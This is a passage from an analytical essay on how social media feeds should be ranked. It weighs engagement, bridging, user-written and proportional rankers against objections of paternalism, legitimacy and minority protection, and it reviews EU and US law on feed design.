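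*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (2024) distinguishes revealed preferences, which are what people pick from the options in front of them, from considered preferences, which are what they would pick if they were well informed, had more options and could control their impulses. *Recommended Selves* (2026) makes a similar point about second-order desires, or desires about what to desire. A man who reads political quarrels at midnight and wishes he didn't want to has a second-order desire that doesn't show in his clicks. The paper draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that nobody can reliably infer a person's preferences from their actions. The Twitter audit described earlier supports this, since users rated the ranker's political tweets lower than the chronological ones.

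But what people say they want is not a perfect guide either. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. Perhaps heavy users know best what an algorithm does for them, or perhaps people who like algorithmic feeds become heavy users. People also use chronological feeds less. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from Twitter, where users the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Some people who tell pollsters they prefer chronological feeds may be giving the answer that sounds responsible.

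Considered preferences are also hypothetical, which gives whoever estimates them a lot of freedom. A designer who believes everybody would, on reflection, want civil debate can attribute that wish to people who have never expressed it. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers can justify almost any coercion by claiming to serve people's "real" selves. The gap between what people click on and what they wish for is therefore a good reason to ask users what they want rather than decide it for them.

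### Every ranking is already a choice

A common reply to the paternalism objection is that designers have no neutral order to override. A federal judge in Florida observed in 2026 that "posts can only be ahead of or below other posts". Engagement ranking also requires choices. For example, X counts a reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like, which its users never asked it to do. Masnick (2026) argues in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* that even a feed meant to mirror users' interests depends on the site's judgment about what they want.

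This shows that engagement also needs a justification, but not that every objective needs the same amount. Every ranker has to select something, but it still matters whether it selects what users want or what its designers think users ought to see. Ranking for engagement is at least an attempt to predict what users want, though a poor one.

One way to guess better is to serve users' long-term preferences instead of their momentary temptations. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) proposes this and compares it to libertarian paternalism, Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler's idea that institutions may steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. The paper expressly rejects a "pro-social" role for its ranker, and the ranker would impose no moral constraints beyond users' own desires. This largely avoids the paternalism objection but gives up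 part of the case for deliberation, because the ranker should show someone nothing but football and jokes about the other party if that is what they want after careful thought.

### Protecting users and protecting others

To justify giving that person anything else, a designer has to appeal to the interests of other people. John Stuart Mill held that society may override an adult's choices only to prevent harm to others. By that standard, it is paternalistic to stop a man from drinking at home but not to stop him from driving afterwards. Advocates of bridging mostly argue that it prevents harm to others. The Ash Center brief, for example, warns of a "division threshold" beyond which democracy can no longer function.

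*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* adds that clicks can't express some of the things people value as a society, because no single click decides them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people share a network. A feed full of hostile posts gives its user 1 unit of enjoyment, but the user's angry replies and shares reduce the enjoyment of each of the other 99 people by 0.03 units. If everyone uses the hostile feed, each person gains 1 unit and loses 99 × 0.03 = 2.97, so everyone is worse off. Yet nobody gains by giving it up alone, because the harm from a person's own feed falls on others. All 100 might vote for a different ranker while clicking on hostile posts every day, and changing the ranker would then be no more paternalistic than a speed limit.

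The conclusion depends on the size of the harm. If the harm were 0.005 units per person instead of 0.03, each user would lose only about 0.5 and be better off overall. The reranking trials found small effects on dislike between the parties and slightly worse experiences for users, and those worse experiences count against the change. Some effects on others are also not harms in the relevant sense, since a reader who thinks less of a party because of a true report has not been wronged. The argument from harm to others is sound in principle, but the current evidence supports only mild measures that people can easily opt out of.

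Designers could also get their justification from users. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that recommenders should learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about how their own preferences may change. Someone might want a feed that makes her more patient with people she disagrees with, and a ranker that did so would be carrying out her wishes. This answers the paternalism objection better than any appeal to her hidden self. But her consent has to be specific and easy to withdraw, because a feed that changes what she wants might also change what she consents to. Her consent also doesn't cover other users. The participants in the trial by Stray and colleagues had agreed to let researchers alter their feeds, but a platform's billions of users have not.

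### Who authorized the objective

Even if a new ranker helps the shopkeeper understand the people who want to close her street, she may still ask who decided that it should. If the council closes the street, she can read the minutes, challenge the decision in court and vote against the councillors. She has none of these options when a company raises its ranker's weight on bridging from 0 to 0.5, and she probably never finds out about the change.

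In an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching on the ranked feed moved some users' political opinions to the right, and switching it off did not move them back. Dolan (2026), in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, describes this as a possible lasting footprint. The experiment doesn't show that anyone at X intended the shift. A company that adopted a ranker to reduce polarization would be changing political attitudes on purpose, and anyone who objects to an unintended shift has reason to object to a deliberate one too, even if they like the result. Users might not notice the change, since most participants in a trial that moved hostile posts up and down X's feed reported no effect on their experience.

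The same trial shows how easily someone could reverse such a tool, since Piccardi and colleagues used one classifier both to demote hostile posts and to add them. A later owner who profited from anger would only need to change a sign in the formula. Platforms change hands, as Twitter did in 2022, and governments can also intervene in ranking. Florida passed a law in 2021 that restricts how platforms rank posts by or about political candidates.

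Bridging can serve those in power even if nobody tampers with it. Suppose that 85% of the opposition and 20% of the governing party's supporters approve of a report on a minister's corruption. If the bridging score is the lower of the two approval rates, the report scores only 0.20, so the minister's most loyal supporters can keep it ranked low by withholding their approval.

An owner can abuse an engagement ranker as easily as a bridging ranker, by adding a bonus for favoured accounts, so that risk is not a reason to prefer engagement. But bridging requires a platform to estimate its users' political leanings, and a government could use those estimates to find its critics.

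### Bridging and justified anger

Some political theorists object to the aim of deliberation itself. Chantal Mouffe distinguishes antagonism, in which opponents treat each other as enemies with no right to take part, from agonism, in which adversaries fight over their positions but accept each other as legitimate. She holds that irreconcilable conflict always remains possible in politics. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) explains that agonistic politics in her sense can be passionate and deeply contentious, so long as each side upholds the other's right to participate.

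On this view, a ranker that promotes what both sides already like treats conflict as a fault. It also tends to favour the centre, since the posts most acceptable to two opposed groups often lie between them.

Some supporters of deliberation share part of this worry. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, argue that citizens' assemblies train people to tolerate conflict and feel the weight of others' experiences, and that AI can take away the "productive friction" this requires. They warn against "F-bomb translators", which soften harsh language, and against software that produces a consensus without people meeting. They would prefer AI to point out when an emerging consensus has not addressed a strong objection.

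A civil rights claim shows what is at stake. Suppose a city's police stop Black drivers far more often than white drivers who drive the same way. A man posts an angry account of his fourth stop this year, includes the figures on stops by race, and demands that the police end the practice. Someone else posts a photograph of police officers and residents at a barbecue. The table uses invented numbers and the earlier bridging formula, in which λ is the weight on the lower of the two groups' approval rates.

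| | Engagement | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry account of the stops | 0.8 | 90% | 15% | 0.80 | 0.475 |
| Barbecue photograph | 0.5 | 65% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.55 |

When bridging gets half the weight, the barbecue post ranks first. The man's post ranks lower because group 2 rejects it, but that rejection isn't evidence that he is wrong. A ranker that also penalized moral outrage would rank his post even lower.

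Bridging can fail him in another way. Suppose the two groups are political parties, and Black residents make up 15% of one and 3% of the other. If everyone except Black residents approved of a post saying the stops are fair, it would have 85% approval in one party and 97% in the other, for a bridging score of 0.85. Bridging protects a minority from being outvoted if the system counts that minority as one of its groups, but not if its members are spread among the groups.

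Advocates of bridging reply that they want constructive conflict, not less conflict. Ovadya and Thorburn's definition of bridging allows for such conflict, but *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* notes that designers usually translate the aim into diverse approval. Stray and colleagues write that conflict is a basic feature of democracy and not necessarily harmful. By that standard, a good ranker would help the man's account reach people in group 2, who may never have heard one like it.

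The reply is convincing about the aim, but the usual formula has the opposite effect. A designer who takes the reply seriously needs a different rule, such as demoting only posts that deny opponents' right to take part. The man's post would keep its place, while a post saying that people like him should not vote would be demoted. This rule is close to Mouffe's own distinction, though classifiers may struggle to apply it. Researchers who studied trending topics on X coded posts partly by whether they denied an opponent's legitimacy, but they acknowledge that their "criticism" category covers calm, issue-focused disagreement and misses much of what Mouffe would accept.

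Another option is to give each body of opinion a share of the feed. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* points out that bridging typically lacks theoretical guarantees, such as proportional representation. Under a proportional rule, if 20% of users supported posts like the man's, such posts would fill about two of every ten places for political posts, regardless of what other users thought of them. His views would be shown, but the rule wouldn't reward anyone for explaining themselves to the other side. A platform could combine the two rules by reserving places in proportion to support and then using bridging to choose among the posts competing for each place.

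### Letting users write their own ranker

If nobody has the authority to choose an objective for everyone, perhaps each person should choose their own. El Malki and colleagues built Bonsai, a tool that lets people on the social network Bluesky do this by describing the feed they want in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and rules about what to include and exclude, and the user can edit both. The model then scores posts against the rules, and the user decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the final order.

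The researchers tested Bonsai with 15 Bluesky users for an average of 12 days, according to Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?* The participants built 36 feeds. Many enjoyed the control, and one liked being able to reply to a post without worrying that the ranker would show them more like it. Others already felt in control of engagement-based feeds because they were careful about what they clicked on.

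The effort of building a feed was a problem. Four participants worked hard on their feeds and thought it worthwhile, and five were satisfied after minimal editing. The other six were dissatisfied with their first feed and either abandoned it or built another. The participants were volunteers, and some had built feeds before, so the general public would probably have less patience. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) lists "recommender controls that people use" among the field's open problems.

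User-written feeds answer the paternalism objection well, since nobody overrides the user, but they do much less for deliberation. For 15 of the 36 feeds, participants asked Bonsai to filter something out, in some cases politics. One participant wrote that "a bit of liberal bias is ok, but I don't want conservative outlets". Another felt uneasy about writing such rules, even though an ordinary feed would have created the same echo chamber without instructions. That unease may be useful, because it makes people face a choice that an engagement ranker makes for them silently.

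People who don't want to write their own rules could choose a feed made by someone else. Northwestern's IPR reports that Bluesky's open design, which lets outsiders supply feeds, made possible the trial mentioned earlier, in which researchers assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to three custom-built rankers. On such a network, a church, newspaper or university could offer a bridging feed, and users could drop it if its owner changed for the worse. But the Ash Center brief argues that a choice of rankers still rewards those who divide people unless some rankers use bridging. If only 3% of users choose a bridging feed, authors will keep writing for the other 97%.

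### Defaults, and the choice EU law requires

Most people use whatever feed a platform gives them first, so the default may matter more than the list of alternatives. The Ash Center brief argues that since there has to be a default, it should be bridging rather than engagement or chronological order. An opt-in bridging feed would respect users more but reach mainly people who already like the idea. A platform could also ask new users to choose, with no option selected in advance. That would remove the default, but the company would still influence the choice through how it describes the options.

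The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one recommender system that isn't based on profiling, meaning that it doesn't use personal data to predict what a user will like (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The rule covers services that at least about 10% of the EU's population use each month. It doesn't ban engagement ranking or require bridging, and a plain chronological feed would satisfy it.

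A legal right to choose is of little use if the setting is hard to find or keeps switching back. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over this. The court ordered Meta to let users switch feeds easily where they view them, and to stop its apps from resetting the choice when someone checked messages or closed the app. An appeal court upheld the order and doubled the penalty for disobeying it. Bits of Freedom reports in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that at least 4% of users still had the old design two months after many others had received the new one. By August 2026 Meta appeared to be complying, and it has since taken the case to the highest court. The EU's courts have not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the Act in this way.

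### Disclosure and audits

Disclosure addresses the complaint about hidden influence. The Digital Services Act requires the largest services to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to civic discourse and elections, and to submit to independent audits. They must also explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of global annual turnover. In August 2026 it extended these duties to ChatGPT, which it classed as a very large search engine, so the law now covers feeds and at least one chatbot.

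The Commission's recent demands concern compulsive use more than political division. In July 2026 it told Meta to change features that keep people on Facebook and Instagram, citing the risk to children and vulnerable adults (AFP, *EU tells Meta to change Facebook, Instagram's 'addictive design'*, 2026). In November it told TikTok to change its "For You" feed (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). The duty to protect civic discourse might one day support a demand for less divisive ranking. Officials would then have to define healthy discourse, and critics could ask who authorized them to.

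The public learns little from published code alone. X has released much of its code, but outside readers still couldn't confirm which rules were in force. Access to data is more useful because it lets researchers test how a ranker affects people. But informing the public, even fully, doesn't give it a say in the objective.

### Objectives set by citizens' forums

The Ash Center brief suggests asking the affected public what recommendation systems should reward, which it calls "platform democracy". The closest thing to a large test was a set of national forums on chatbots, held in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. According to Stanford CDDRL, 1,545 people took part in 166 small groups on Stanford's automated video platform and questioned panels of competing experts. Each country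 had a control group.

The participants considered which sources chatbots should draw on, and whether chatbots should tailor their answers to people's past conversations or online activity. They also discussed how human-like chatbots should be and whether people should be able to use them for romantic relationships. After deliberating, participants viewed AI more positively, especially those who had known little about it. The attitudes of people who used AI and people who didn't also moved closer together.

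The forums show that ordinary people in four countries can discuss detailed rules for chatbots. They give Meta only a weak mandate, because the company helped to organize them and Stanford's statement that the results will inform research and policy recommendations doesn't commit Meta to anything. The shift in favour of AI should also be interpreted cautiously. Participants in an earlier Deliberative Poll on the use of AI in refugee placement, welfare programmes and parole also became more supportive as they learned more. Knowledge may be reassuring, but a company has an obvious interest in consultations that make people like its product.

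A public body could convene such a forum with more authority, especially if it announced beforehand what it would do with the conclusions. California already runs a deliberation programme, Engaged California, and the Ash Center reports that a new law is meant to make it last.

Even a well-run forum would leave hard questions to engineers. If it concluded that feeds should reward understanding without becoming dull, they would still have to translate that into a value of λ and a list of groups. The organizers could leave less to the engineers by having participants compare sample feeds built with different weights. Global platforms would also have to decide what to do if Brazilians and Germans chose differently. A majority in the forum might well prefer the barbecue to the angry driver, so the objective it chose would need limits that protect minorities.

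### What US law allows

In the United States, a forum or legislature could not easily impose its choice of objective on a platform, because the First Amendment restricts government control of speech. The leading case on feeds is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate and rank posts. The Court returned both cases to lower courts but said that compiling and curating other people's speech can be protected expression. It also said that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* quotes the Court's rejection of laws that aim at "improving, or better balancing, the marketplace of ideas".

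The Court did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies none of the platform's own content standards. Two federal judges have since approached that question differently. In the Florida case, Judge Robert Hinkle held in June 2026 that "the First Amendment applies to mixed curation", in which people set standards and algorithms do much of the sorting. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, quote him as saying that a law can still regulate such feeds if it passes the proper constitutional test.

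A California law bars platforms from giving minors personalized feeds without a parent's consent. Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Meta, TikTok and YouTube had argued that their feeds express a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Davila replied that such a feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives Davila's example of a platform that promotes cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good. A ban on posts that encourage self-harm, by contrast, expresses a moral judgment.

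Masnick objects that editors also often guess what an audience wants. The companies have appealed, and Davila has declined to suspend the law during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). If Davila's reasoning is upheld, states will have more room to restrict engagement-based feeds, at least for children.

They would not gain the same freedom to require bridging. A bridging ranker promotes posts for a quality its operator values, which looks much more like the editorial judgment protected in *Moody* than like a feed that only reflects users' behavior. A law ordering platforms to use one to make citizens less divided would also have an aim very close to the one the Court rejected. A legislature could try to cite another interest, such as preventing violence, and EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the justices left room for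 curation rules with a valid purpose. But the state would need evidence that engagement ranking causes the harm and that bridging reduces it, and the field trials found no change in support for partisan violence. Courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose how a feed works, since they judge disclosure rules by a different standard, as Just Security explains.

A platform that adopted bridging voluntarily would therefore probably have stronger constitutional protection than one that ranked purely by engagement. The same protection would make it hard for a later government to order the platform to drop bridging or reverse it, but would not prevent a later owner from doing either.
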